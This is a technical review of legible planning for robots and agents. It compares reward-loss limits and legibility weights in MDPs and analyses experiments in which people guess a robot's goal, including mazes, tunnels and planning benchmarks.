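Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, measured the effect in nine standard planning domains. For each problem, their program generated up to 200 plans that reached the goal and picked the one that made the goal clearest on average over its steps. When the observer saw every action, the chosen plans were on average 6.24 times as long as the optimal ones in a blocks domain and 3.21 times as long in a logistics domain. In both, the agent could keep raising its legibility by repeating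 loops of actions. In an intrusion-detection domain, the chosen plans were no longer than the optimal ones, so the danger depends heavily on the task. Averaged over all the domains, the chosen plans were 1.36 times as long as the optimal ones when the program had 50 plans to choose from and 2.09 times as long when it had 200, which suggests that restricting the number of candidates helped limit plan length.

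### Limiting the loss over the whole task

The standard way to set a fixed limit on lost reward is a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises one objective while keeping the expected total of another within a bound. Here the agent looks for the most legible policy among those whose reward loss, V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀), is at most δ.

Linear programming can solve such a problem. The program has one variable for each state-action pair: the expected number of times the agent takes that action in that state, discounted if necessary. If legibility and task reward use the same discount factor, both totals are weighted sums of these variables, so the limit on lost reward becomes one more linear constraint.

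The best policy under such a limit may have to choose actions at random. In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein give an example with two paths to a goal. The upper path costs 0 on the main objective and 1 on the secondary one, and the lower path has the reverse costs. If the agent may lose up to 0.3 on the main objective, its best policy takes the lower path with probability 0.3, which cuts the expected secondary cost from 1 to 0.7. An agent that cannot randomise must stay on the upper path, because the lower path would exceed the limit. The randomising agent loses either 0 or 1 on any given run, so the limit of 0.3 holds only on average.

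When there is no discounting, a whole-task limit can also ensure that the agent reaches its goal. Miura and colleagues assume that some policy always reaches the goal, and that every policy that might never reach it has an infinite expected cost on the main objective. They prove that there is then a best policy within the limit that reaches the goal with probability 1, because a policy that might never reach the goal would exceed any finite limit.

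### Limiting the loss at each step

For an L-MDP, the linear program would need variables for every reachable combination of world state and belief, and there may be very many. Miura and Zilberstein therefore propose a cheaper rule, which restricts each action separately:

V*(s) − Q*(s,a) ≤ δ for every action the agent takes.

The designer solves the ordinary MDP for the true goal, deletes every action that breaks the rule, and then solves the L-MDP with the remaining actions. An optimal action has a shortfall of 0, so every state keeps at least one action.

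In the three-route example, the agent takes the direct route if δ is below 1, the middle one if δ is at least 1 but below 3, and the wide one if δ is 3 or more. The table compares these choices with the best random mixture under a whole-task limit of the same size.

| δ | Route under the per-step rule | Observer's probability for A | Best mixture under a whole-task limit | Average probability for A |
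|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Direct | 0.43 | Direct or middle, equally often | 0.64 |
| 1 | Middle | 0.85 | Middle | 0.85 |
| 2 | Middle | 0.85 | Middle or wide, equally often | 0.91 |
| 3 | Wide | 0.98 | Wide | 0.98 |

The agent makes only one decision here, so the two limits differ only in whether they allow random choice. Miura and colleagues saw the same contrast in a simulated search for a survivor, where the main aim was to save time and the secondary aim was to save fuel. The results jumped from one balance to another as they changed the per-step limit, while the whole-task limit allowed finer adjustment. The jumps matter less if the designer only wants a safe cap. A person who watches the agent once may also prefer an agent that behaves the same way every time.

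When the agent makes many decisions, the per-step rule also limits the total. The reward loss equals the expected discounted sum of the single-step shortfalls, and none of them exceeds δ, so

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) ≤ δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, the agent loses at most 2.0. For a task of H steps without discounting, the same argument gives a bound of δH. The γ in the bound is the task's discount factor. An L-MDP may use a different discount factor for legibility without affecting the guarantee.

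Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, had proved the same bound for agents that rank their objectives by importance and allow some slack in the more important ones. Their example is a semi-autonomous car whose driver will accept a slightly longer journey to do less of the driving. They use the bound to set the per-step limit, multiplying the total loss they will allow by 1−γ. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein used ranked objectives with slack to reduce an agent's harmful side effects, so the technique has uses beyond legibility.

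The bound assumes that the agent concedes the full δ at every step, which it will rarely have reason to do. The rule also excludes any single concession above δ, however rare. Suppose one step with a shortfall of 0.15 would settle the observer's doubts. With δ = 0.1 the agent is not allowed to take it, even though it may lose up to 2.0 in total through smaller concessions. To allow that one step, a designer has to raise δ to 0.15 everywhere, which weakens the guarantee to 3.0. Miura and colleagues warn that restricting actions one state at a time can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one available. On one of their simulated racetracks, however, the per-step method failed to use its allowance, yet the other costs came out about the same.

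A fixed limit on lost reward is hard to apply one state at a time because losses in different states count toward the same total. Suppose an agent may lose 1 in total and has two chances to make a detour, each of which loses 1. It can make either detour but not both, yet a rule applied to each state separately has to permit both or neither. Fard and Pineau met this problem in medical decision support, where a program offers a doctor several good treatments at each stage and has to guarantee the result whichever the doctor picks. In *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014), they give a small MDP with two sets of options, each of which keeps the outcome within 5% of the optimum. If the doctor may choose from both sets, the guarantee fails. They call their state-by-state test "conservative" because it is always safe but leaves out options that a planner could have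 added.

### An agent that may wait for ever

The per-step rule does not guarantee a limit on the total lost reward if there is no discounting and no fixed number of steps. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 each turn until it reaches its goal. Waiting for a turn has a shortfall of 1 and leaves the agent in the same state. If δ is 1 or more, the rule therefore allows the agent to wait forever.

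Lowering δ cannot limit the agent to a few steps away from the goal. On the open grid described earlier, every shortfall is 0, 1 or 2, so any δ below 1 allows only optimal actions. To allow even one step away from the goal, the designer has to set δ to at least 2, which allows any number of such steps.

Whether the agent uses this freedom depends on what it gains. An L-MDP agent is penalized for every step on which the observer is unsure, so it has no reason to stand still unless standing still is informative. Repeated behavior is sometimes informative, though. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a legible agent whose observer can see only some of the cells in a grid. The agent visits a visible cell near its goal several times to strengthen the observer's belief, then goes to the goal.

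Discounting makes the total loss finite, but the agent may still never arrive. If an agent is d steps from its goal, waiting for one turn adds one more turn's penalty at the end of the journey, which discounting reduces to γ^d. At γ = 0.95 and a distance of 45 steps, this is 0.099, just within a δ of 0.1, so the agent may wait there forever. Its total loss would then be 1.99. That is within the bound of 2.0, and a whole-task limit of 2.0 would not stop it either. If the task instead gives a single reward of 1 on arrival, each turn of waiting loses at most 0.05, so the same δ lets the agent wait at any distance. The agent can lose at most 1 in total, so a guarantee of 2.0 rules out nothing. A designer therefore has to compare δ/(1−γ) with the value of the whole task before relying on that bound.

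One way to enforce a fixed limit is to add the remaining allowance to the state. After each action the planner subtracts the discounted shortfall, and the agent may take only actions whose discounted shortfall is no larger than what remains. Neither the total discounted shortfall on any run nor the expected loss can then exceed the starting allowance. With an allowance of 1 and no discounting, the agent could make either of the two detours but not both, and it could wait for one turn but not for two. The drawback is that the planner must track another quantity in a state that already contains a belief.

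### The price in computation

An L-MDP represents the observer more faithfully than PoLMDP does, but it takes more computing time. An agent with four actions can produce over a million sequences in ten steps, and each may leave the observer with a different belief. The per-step rule also reduces this number. If it leaves two actions in every state, there are only 1,024 sequences. Planning is harder still with more elaborate observers. Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, argue that planning for an observer in its most general form requires an interactive POMDP, a hard-to-solve model in which agents reason about one another's hidden beliefs. An L-MDP avoids much of this difficulty by fixing in advance how the observer draws conclusions.

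Even so, the amount of computation an L-MDP needs was one of the reasons for developing PoLMDP. Faria and colleagues object that earlier methods for legible behaviour beyond robot motion either assume that the outcome of every action is certain or take too much computation. An L-MDP allows for uncertain outcomes, so only the second objection can apply to it. PoLMDP leaves the belief out of the state, so its planner never considers more states than the task has, however long the agent acts.

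Better algorithms may narrow the gap, at least for whole-task limits. Miura and colleagues tested a search method that builds the linear program gradually and ignores states that a good policy is unlikely to visit. In one set of 30 rescue problems with about 89 million states each, solving the full linear program failed every time within limits of one hour of computing time and 2 gigabytes of memory. The search solved 26 to 28 of them, depending on the variant, and generated fewer than 4,000 states on average. It gained little on a racetrack where it had to explore more than half of the states. None of these problems included an observer's belief, so they do not show how well the method would work on an L-MDP.

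A designer can use the L-MDP's limit even when an L-MDP is impractical. The derivation of δ/(1−γ) uses only the task's Q-values, so the bound holds for any legibility score the agent maximises, including PoLMDP's. In the earlier example of a room with two doors, a PoLMDP agent with β = 1 chose a route that earned 2 less reward than the optimal one. Entering that route has a shortfall of 2, so any δ below 2 keeps the agent on the optimal route at every β. The agent that preferred to stand one step from its goal had a shortfall of 0.9 for each turn it waited, so any δ below 0.9 would make it enter the goal.

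## How does a weight on legibility trade it against reward, and how should it be set?

A designer can trade legibility against reward by multiplying a legibility score by a weight α and adding the result to the reward. The agent then departs from the optimal policy only where the gain in legibility, multiplied by α, exceeds the reward it loses. A limit δ, by contrast, caps the reward an agent may lose regardless of how much legibility it gains. With a limit of 1, an agent will give up the whole unit even if that only raises the observer's probability for its goal from 0.98 to 0.99.

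### Adjusting an agent that is already trained

Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, apply a weight to agents that learn their Q-values by trial and error. The agent has several trained policies and is following one of them. In each state it takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + α ln P(true policy | s,a).

Q(s,a) is the Q-value under the policy the agent is following. P is the probability that a simulated observer assigns to that policy after seeing the action. The observer starts each step with equal probability on every policy, so the agent's earlier actions don't affect P. Because the observer infers a policy rather than a destination, the rule also works for tasks with no end point.

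The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the second term is a penalty. It is 0 when the observer is certain of the true policy and −0.69α when P is one half. Doubling P always raises the term by 0.69α, whether P goes from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.4 to 0.8.

The agent needs no retraining, because the rule uses only Q-values the agent already has. A PoLMDP designer has to solve the last MDP again whenever β changes, but a designer using this rule can change α while the agent is running.

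At α = 0 the agent follows the optimal policy, and in any given state a larger α can only move it further away. To see why, write L(a) for ln P(true policy | s,a), and suppose the agent takes action a at weight α₁ and action b at a larger weight α₂. Each action was the best at its own weight, so

Q(a) + α₁L(a) ≥ Q(b) + α₁L(b) and Q(b) + α₂L(b) ≥ Q(a) + α₂L(a).

Adding the two inequalities gives (α₂ − α₁)(L(b) − L(a)) ≥ 0, so b is at least as legible as a. The first inequality then shows that b's Q-value is no higher than a's. PoLMDP's β does not have this property. The result for α covers only one state at a time. Over a whole task, changing α also changes which states the agent visits, so its total reward loss may occasionally fall as α rises.

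Any positive α breaks ties in favour of the most legible action. Persiani and Hellström illustrate the rule on an open 7-by-7 grid with three goals in the corners. Under the ordinary policies, the agent walked to a wall next to the goal and then along it. With α = 1, the agent chose whichever wall did not also lead to another goal, and for one goal it walked up the middle of the grid to stay away from the other two.

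### What the rule leaves out by considering one step

Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent acts optimally after the present action. But the agent will apply the same rule at the next step and may give up more reward there, so Q(s,a) can overstate what it will earn. The legibility term also covers only the present action, so it leaves out the benefit of reaching a state where later actions will be clear.

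Suppose an agent bound for A can take a short road or a long one, and both roads also lead to B. On the short road, the routes to A and B are the same for three more steps, and the observer's probability for A stays at 0.5 throughout. The long road costs 1 more for either goal, but the routes split immediately, and the observer assigns A a probability of 0.95 at each of the next three steps. An agent bound for B would choose between the roads in the same way, so the choice of road reveals nothing about the goal. The rule therefore picks the short road at every α.

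A designer who wants the agent to plan for legibility can add α ln P to the reward at every step and solve the MDP again. The three clear steps are then worth 1.93α more than the three ambiguous ones, and the agent takes the long road when α exceeds 0.52. This requires the extra planning that Persiani and Hellström's rule avoids.

### A limit on the loss

Persiani and Hellström do not derive a bound on the lost reward, but one follows directly from the rule. Write a* for the optimal action in state s and p for the observer's probability for the true policy after seeing it. If the agent takes another action a, that action must have at least as high a total:

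Q(s,a) + α ln P(true policy | s,a) ≥ V*(s) + α ln p.

Since ln P is at most 0, rearranging gives

V*(s) − Q(s,a) ≤ α ln(1/p).

In the three-route example p is 0.43, so the agent can lose at most 0.85α. Where the optimal action already gives the true policy a probability of 0.99, the agent can lose at most 0.01α. The agent can give up the most reward only where optimal behaviour would most mislead an observer, which is where the observer most needs it to do so.

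The probability p cannot be arbitrarily small. A softmax observer thinks that an agent with |A| actions will take its best one with a probability of at least 1/|A|. If there are N equally likely policies, and all the others would certainly lead to the same action, Bayes' rule gives p = 1/(1 + |A|(N−1)). This is the worst case, so the shortfall at any step is at most

α ln(1 + |A|(N−1)).

With three actions and four policies, the bound is 2.3α. As with δ, dividing a per-step bound by 1−γ bounds the total reward loss.

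A different bound is often more useful for an agent that solves the MDP again with α ln P added to the reward. The agent's combined total is at least as high as the optimal policy's, so the reward it loses is at most α times the expected discounted sum of ln(1/p) along the optimal path. A designer can compute this sum before choosing α by simulating the optimal policy and recording ln(1/p) at each step.

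Both bounds depend on a score that cannot rise above 0. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar one-step rule, but its score has no upper limit. It scores an action by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the true goal to its probability under the most easily confused rival. With the three routes and β = 1, an agent using this score switches to the middle route at a weight of 0.5 and to the wide route at 1. If the earlier fourth route, which loses 15 units of reward, is also available, the agent takes it at any weight above 2. With ln P as the score, the agent takes that route only at a weight of about 490 or more. Liu and colleagues prevent extreme detours by having their robot consider only directions within a cone around the most efficient one.

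Without discounting, a per-step limit δ can let an agent wait forever. Persiani and Hellström's rule avoids this in simple cases. Suppose there are two goals, A and B, all outcomes are certain, and every action has a positive cost that is the same whichever goal the agent has. Define the agent's lead as the cost of the cheapest path to B minus the cost of the cheapest path to A. To a softmax observer, an action is more legible the more it increases the lead. An optimal action never reduces the lead, and an agent bound for A takes a costlier action only if it increases the lead more than an optimal action would. Going round in a loop, or standing still, would return the lead to its starting value, so no action along the way could increase it, and every action would have to be optimal. But optimal actions always bring the agent closer to A, so the agent never visits the same place twice. In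 a finite world, it therefore reaches A whatever the value of α.

### The tunnel experiment

Persiani and Hellström tested several values of α on an agent that travels through a tunnel 12 cells wide and 200 long. The agent sees 20 cells ahead and can move up, move down or keep its position. It receives 1 for each cell of its own colour and −10 for hitting an obstacle, which also ends the episode. Cells of other colours have no effect on its reward. The researchers trained a Deep Q-Network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, on 30,000 random tunnels with one colour each. They then overlaid four such tunnels to make one tunnel with four colours, which gave four sets of Q-values for an observer to choose between.

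The results are averages over 200 episodes. Legibility is the average probability the observer assigns to the true policy after seeing a single action. The own-colour ratio is the reward the agent collected divided by the maximum available. The other-colour ratio instead uses the reward the agent would have collected if it were seeking another colour. Success means reaching the end without hitting an obstacle.

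| α | Legibility | Own-colour ratio | Other-colour ratio | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.87 |

The agent became more legible mainly by avoiding other colours. Raising α from 0 to 1 increased legibility by 0.18 and led to 4 more collisions per 100 tunnels. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased legibility by only 0.03 and led to 8 more, about twelve times as many collisions for the same gain in legibility. The own-colour ratio barely changed over that second range, so a designer who tracked only that ratio would have missed the extra collisions. With a penalty of 10 units per collision, the rise in the collision rate from 1% to 13% reduces the agent's reward by an average of 1.2 units per tunnel,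 in addition to the reward lost from any coloured cells it no longer reaches. In some of the layouts that Persiani and Hellström plotted, a high α kept the agent off its own colour entirely because another colour was nearby.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. With 200 episodes, a success rate of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.015, so the results do not show which of α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 is safest.

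The collisions at low α are surprising. At α = 0.1 the bound allows a shortfall of at most 0.23 per step, while steering into an avoidable obstacle loses about 10, so an agent with exact Q-values would never do it. The extra collisions probably come from errors in the network's estimates, or from many slightly riskier positions over 200 steps. Either way, the per-step bound did not keep the agent safe, and a designer who relies on learned Q-values should measure the loss as well as calculate it.

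With four policies, guessing would give a legibility of 0.25, so the optimal agent was barely legible from any single action. An observer who remembered earlier actions could do much better than 0.51 by the end of a tunnel. But the observer was simulated using the agent's own Q-network, and no people took part. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can make itself legible to the observer model it optimises for, but not that people would understand it. Persiani and Hellström call both agent and observer greedy, but a strictly greedy observer would give probability 0 to every suboptimal action, and the agent would then never deviate. Their observer must have allowed for some error, but they do not report how much.

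Liu and colleagues found a similar levelling-off with people. In their simulation, 20 participants steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring objects while a program inferred the target and helped. Halfway through, they said which object they thought the program had inferred. They were right in 54% of trials when the weight was 0, 96% when it was 5 and 99% when it was 10. Doubling the weight from 5 to 10 added little accuracy, and some participants found the assistance at 10 too assertive.

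### How weights compare with limits

In the three-route example with β = 1, an agent that follows Persiani and Hellström's rule takes the direct route until α reaches about 1.46, the middle route until α reaches about 13.96, and the wide route above that. Each threshold is the extra reward lost by switching divided by the gain in ln P, which is 1/0.686 for the first switch and 2/0.143 for the second. With a limit δ, the agent switches at 1 and 3, the total reward lost by taking the middle and wide routes.

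A designer can set a limit on lost reward without knowing anything about the observer, but the effect of a weight depends on the observer model. If the observer reasons with β = 2, the agent switches to the middle route at α = 1.36 and to the wide one only at α = 99, because the middle route is now so clear that the wide one adds almost nothing. An agent with α = 20 would give up 1 unit of reward for this observer and 3 for the less perceptive one. This is sensible, but an error in β becomes an error in how much reward the agent gives up.

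The weight α works better than the limit δ when an agent passes through many different situations. At δ = 1, the agent may give up a full unit of reward in every state, however little legibility it gains. At α = 1.5, it would still give up one unit here by taking the middle route, but it would give up no more than 0.015 in a state where the optimal action already gave the true goal a probability of 0.99.

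A designer can combine the weight with a limit δ on the shortfall. The agent first discards every action whose shortfall exceeds δ, then applies the weight to the rest. The optimal action is never discarded, so the loss at each step is at most the smaller of δ and α ln(1/p). The limit also protects the agent against a badly estimated observer model, provided the Q-values are accurate.

### An option that no weight selects

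Suppose the three routes instead have losses of 0, 2.5 and 3, and values of ln P of −0.85, −0.60 and −0.02, so the observer assigns the true goal probabilities of 0.43, 0.55 and 0.98. An agent with a loss limit of 2.5 takes the middle route, because it is the clearest one allowed. An agent that weights legibility by α never takes the middle route, but switches straight from the direct route to the wide one at α = 3.61. The middle route has a higher total than the direct one only if α exceeds 10, and at those weights the wide route has a higher total than both.

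A plot with reward loss on the horizontal axis, ln P on the vertical axis and each route as a point shows why. All points with the same total score at a given α lie on a straight line with slope 1/α. The best route is the last point this line touches as it slides upwards. Changing α tilts the line, so the last point can change, but it is always a corner of the upper boundary. The middle route, at a loss of 2.5, has an ln P of −0.60. This is far below the straight line from the direct route to the wide route, which is at −0.16 for the same loss, so the middle route is never the last point touched, whatever the value of α.

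*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the general version of this result, with an example from mining. A company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may well prefer the mixed site, to serve two kinds of customer, even though no pair of prices would make it the most valuable. Weighted sums are still "by far the most popular" way to combine several objectives in an MDP, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

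How much the skipped route matters depends on why the designer cares about the loss. If reward and legibility exchange at a fixed rate, skipping it is right, because giving up another 0.5 of reward raises the observer's probability from 0.55 to 0.98. If a loss above 2.5 means missing a deadline, the wide route is useless, and the designer needs a limit on the loss.

An agent that randomises can do better on average than one that takes the middle route. If it takes the wide route with probability 5/6 and the direct route otherwise, it also loses 2.5 on average, but its average ln P is −0.16 instead of −0.60. It could match the middle route's −0.60 by taking the wide route only 30% of the time, at an average loss of 0.90. So when mixtures are allowed, the middle route is no longer on the reward-legibility frontier, the set of policies where neither reward nor legibility can be raised without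 lowering the other. On any single run, though, the agent loses either 0 or 3, so it sometimes misses the deadline and is otherwise as unclear as before. The survey makes a similar point about medicine, where tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be unacceptable.

For agents that act over many steps, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the frontier lies on the surface of a solid with flat faces when the objectives are long-run averages. The corners are policies without randomness, and every other point is a mixture of a few corners. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) includes the related result that weights can find every policy on the frontier if policies may be random. But at α = 3.61, the direct route, the wide route and all mixtures of them have the same total score, so the weight doesn't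 favor any one of them. A program that returns a single best policy for each α will normally find only the corners. A designer who wants a particular mixture has to set a limit on the average loss.

### The three numbers have units

As with β, values of α from different tasks are not comparable unless the rewards have the same units. The exponent βQ has to be a pure number, so β has units of one over reward. The limit δ is an amount of reward. The weight α is also an amount of reward, the price of one unit of ln P. (If a program uses logarithms to base 2, the same behaviour requires an α only 0.69 times as large.)

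Suppose the losses in the three-route example are in minutes, with β = 1, α = 2 and δ = 1. With either the weight or the limit, the agent takes the middle route. If a programmer converts the rewards to seconds and leaves the settings alone, the loss on the middle route becomes 60 instead of 1. The limit now rules it out. The weight does too, because even complete certainty would be worth only 1.39 to the agent. The observer model also changes, and now describes an agent that chooses almost perfectly. To restore the original behaviour, the programmer must multiply α and δ by 60 and divide β by 60.

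In the tunnel, α = 1 means that the agent will give up at most one coloured cell, or accept a tenth of the penalty for a collision, to multiply the observer's probability by 2.7. In a task whose only reward is 1 on arrival, the same α could lead the agent to give up all of it. Liu and colleagues used weights of 5 and 10 on a screen of 800 by 600 pixels but a weight of 1 for a robot arm in a workspace about 60 centimetres wide. Those weights alone don't show which agent favoured legibility more strongly. Measured effects are easier to compare: on the arm, a weight of 1 made the task take 12% longer and reduced the participants' steering effort by 27%.

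### Choosing a value

A designer who knows how much reward a gain in legibility is worth can calculate α directly. If doubling the observer's probability for the true goal is worth 2 units of reward, α should be 2/0.69, or about 2.9. Few designers will know this in advance, but they can try many values of α, see what each one achieves and choose afterwards. The 2014 survey calls this decision support. A program computes a set of good policies, and the users inspect them and pick one without writing down how they weigh the objectives.

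The designer runs the agent at a series of weights, from 0 up to a value at which its behaviour stops changing. Spacing the nonzero weights by a constant factor helps because the useful range may be wide; in the three-route example, the second switch comes at almost ten times the weight of the first. For each weight, the designer measures the reward loss and the legibility over enough runs to tell real differences from noise. The designer then plots one against the other and removes every setting that another setting beats on both measures. The remaining settings give an estimate of the frontier. Because Persiani and Hellström's rule considers only one step at a time, its policies may fall short of the true frontier. A sweep over δ can fill gaps that a sweep over α leaves, including options like the skipped route.

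In the tunnel results, α = 0.5 was more legible and slightly safer than α = 0.1, and α = 1 was as legible as α = 2 with fewer collisions. If only success and legibility matter, the values worth considering are therefore 0, 0.5, 1 and 5. A designer who requires a success rate of 0.95 would pick α = 1. One who also cares about coloured cells might still consider α = 0.1, which gave up none of them. The measure of legibility should come from people, or at least from an observer model other than the one the agent optimises for, because otherwise the plot will overstate how legible large weights make the agent.

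Each task needs its own frontier. In the planning benchmarks described earlier, Persiani and Hellström also tested a weight on plan length instead of legibility. The program chose the plan with the highest value of legibility minus the weight times the number of steps. A weight of 0 gives the most legible plans, and larger weights give shorter ones. The table shows the legibility and length of the chosen plans relative to the optimal ones when the observer sees every action and the program chooses from up to 200 plans.

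| Domain | Legibility, weight 0 | Length, weight 0 | Legibility, weight 0.01 | Length, weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Satellite | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Lifts (miconic) | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
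| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The legibility gained from longer plans varied widely by domain. In the campus domain, plans 10% longer were 32% more legible, while in the grid domain plans 35% longer gained only 3%. In intrusion detection, the program found no plan of any length that was clearer than the optimal one. The same weight also had very different effects across domains. At 0.01, logistics plans were 17% longer than the optimum, but blocks plans were still more than twice as long, and grid plans were 22% longer for a gain too small to show after rounding. At 0.1, the chosen plans were close to optimal in every domain, and nearly all the extra legibility was gone. A weight that works well in one domain is therefore a poor guide to what will work in another, even when both measure plan length in steps.

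Persiani and Hellström's evidence on weights dates from 2021 and 2022. Persiani's doctoral thesis, *Expressing and Recognizing Intentions* (2022), lists the planning benchmarks as a 2021 workshop paper and the tunnel experiment as a 2022 journal paper. A copy of the planning paper with web links accessed in October 2026 has the same tables as the 2021 version. *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022) reprints the tunnel results as previous work and adds no new test of the weight.

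## Do people understand legible behaviour better, and how much deviation is too much?

A high legibility score means that an agent's behaviour would be clear to the observer in its designer's model. To test whether it is also clearer to real people, several research groups have asked people to watch a robot and guess its goal. People generally guess earlier and more accurately when the robot gives up some efficiency to be clear. But further deviation soon stops helping, and in one experiment a very large deviation left people less confident about its goal than a moderate one.

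### Seven paths for a moving dot

Dragan and Srinivasa tested how much deviation helps in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013). Their robot was a dot on a screen, moving towards one of two goals. A program started with the most efficient path and repeatedly adjusted it to raise their time-weighted legibility score, while keeping the path's total cost at or below a cap. They call the region within the cap a "trust region" because they trust the observer model only there. They write the cap as β, but C_max is a clearer name because the cap is unrelated to the inverse temperature, also written β.

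The cap works like a limit δ on the robot's loss over the whole movement, because that loss is the cost of its path minus the cost of the lowest-cost path. When the path reaches the cap, the cap also corresponds to a weight λ, and the program maximises legibility minus λ times the cost, with λ set to keep the path within the cap.

Dragan and Srinivasa generated paths with caps of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, and added the most efficient path for comparison. They recruited 320 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person watched a slow, 28-second video of one path and stopped it as soon as they felt confident about the goal. Earlier correct answers earned more points, and wrong answers earned none. After removing incomplete data and people who failed an attention check, the researchers had 297 results, about 42 per path.

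Every path with a cap of 20 or more scored significantly higher than the efficient path. The average score peaked at a cap of 40. The researchers expected it to fall at higher caps, but it did not fall significantly even at 320.

The individual scores showed a problem that the average had hidden. At the highest caps, people either guessed near the start or waited until the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement confused them. In a follow-up with 90 people, the researchers therefore showed only the first half of each path, and asked for a guess and a confidence rating from 1 to 7. Confidence, with confident wrong answers counted against it, was higher at a cap of 40 than for either the efficient path or the path at 320. People who saw the path at 320 were also much more inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither goal. (The paper prints a p-value of 0.45 for the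 difference in confidence between 40 and 320. The reported t statistic, 2.43 with 57 degrees of freedom, implies about 0.02 before correction for multiple comparisons, so 0.45 is probably a misprint.)

In this scene, legibility stopped improving at a cap of about 40, and the path had become confusing by 320. The follow-up did not test 80 or 160, so the confusion could begin anywhere between 40 and 320. The value of 40 does not apply to other scenes, because the cost is based on squared speed. A path of the same shape but twice the size has four times the cost if the robot completes it in the same time.

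### Why the score keeps rising

With Dragan and Srinivasa's cost, the cheapest way to reach a goal g from a point x costs ½|x − g|², if the time allowed is one unit. Suppose the robot starts at S and is heading for A, and the observer thinks A and B equally likely. When we put this cost into the formula for the observer's inference, the squared terms cancel and leave

log-odds of A against B = (x − S) · (A − B).

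If the goals stand side by side, this is the distance the robot has moved sideways towards A's side, multiplied by the distance between the goals. The term for the path so far has dropped out because it is the same whichever goal the robot has. The score therefore doesn't penalise wasted effort, so a wider bend always raises it. Goals that are close together are also harder to tell apart, because if the distance between them is halved, the robot has to move twice as far sideways to provide the same evidence.

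The inference also assumes that the robot must be heading for A or B, but real people can decide that it is heading for neither. To allow for this, suppose the observer gives each goal a weight that is 1 if the robot has made no detour on the way to it and shrinks as the detour grows, and gives "neither" a fixed weight of 0.01. The table shows the results for the direct, middle and wide routes from the earlier example and for the fourth route, which gives up 15 units of reward.

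| Observer | Direct (loses 0) | Middle (loses 1) | Wide (loses 3) | Fourth (loses 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, considers only A and B | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| β = 1, also considers "neither" | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.82 | below 0.01 |
| β = 0.5, also considers "neither" | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| β = 2, also considers "neither" | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.20 | below 0.01 |

Once "neither" is possible, the probability of A rises and then falls, much as confidence did in the follow-up experiment. How much deviation is too much depends on the weight the observer gives to "neither". If that weight is 0.001 instead of 0.01, the wide route is the clearest to an observer with β = 1, who gives A a probability of 0.96.

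In an experiment reported in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020), participants saw the beginning of a robot's path and guessed whether it was going to pick up coffee or mail. The robot could not turn back, and it had moved so far to the right that it could no longer reach the mail. Under a standard legibility model, this would be strong evidence for coffee, but participants' answers favoured neither goal. The paper concludes that an agent cannot gain legibility by giving up explicability when people are unsure how the agent works. It recommends choosing plans that people would find fairly unsurprising and that still help reveal the goal.

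A cap on cost keeps the robot away from these confusing paths but, as Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge, does not correct the observer model. An agent that could estimate the probability of "neither" would have a reason to stop exaggerating even without a cap.

### Legible policies in a maze

Faria and colleagues tested PoLMDP on 150 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for online studies. Participants watched ten short videos of a robot moving through a maze towards one of six coloured areas. The robot followed the legible policy for one group and the optimal policy for the other. Participants stopped each video when they thought they knew the goal, named it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

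| Measure | Legible policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 85% | 70% |
| Average time | 15.67 s | 18.22 s |
| Average confidence | 6.08 | 5.78 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The gain in accuracy is the most convincing, although the reported test overstates its certainty. The test statistic, 48.9, is about what 1,500 independent answers would give, but the answers were not independent, because each participant gave ten and some people are better at the game. Even if a person's ten answers carried no more information than one, the statistic would still be about 4.9, which is significant at the 5% level.

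The times are harder to interpret, because Faria and colleagues recorded the full length of the video whenever somebody guessed wrong. The group with more wrong answers would therefore have a longer average time even if its correct guesses were no slower. Suppose every video lasted 30 seconds and people who guessed correctly took 13 seconds in both groups. The averages would then be 15.6 and 18.1 seconds, almost exactly the reported figures. People may have guessed faster as well as more accurately, but these averages don't separate the two effects.

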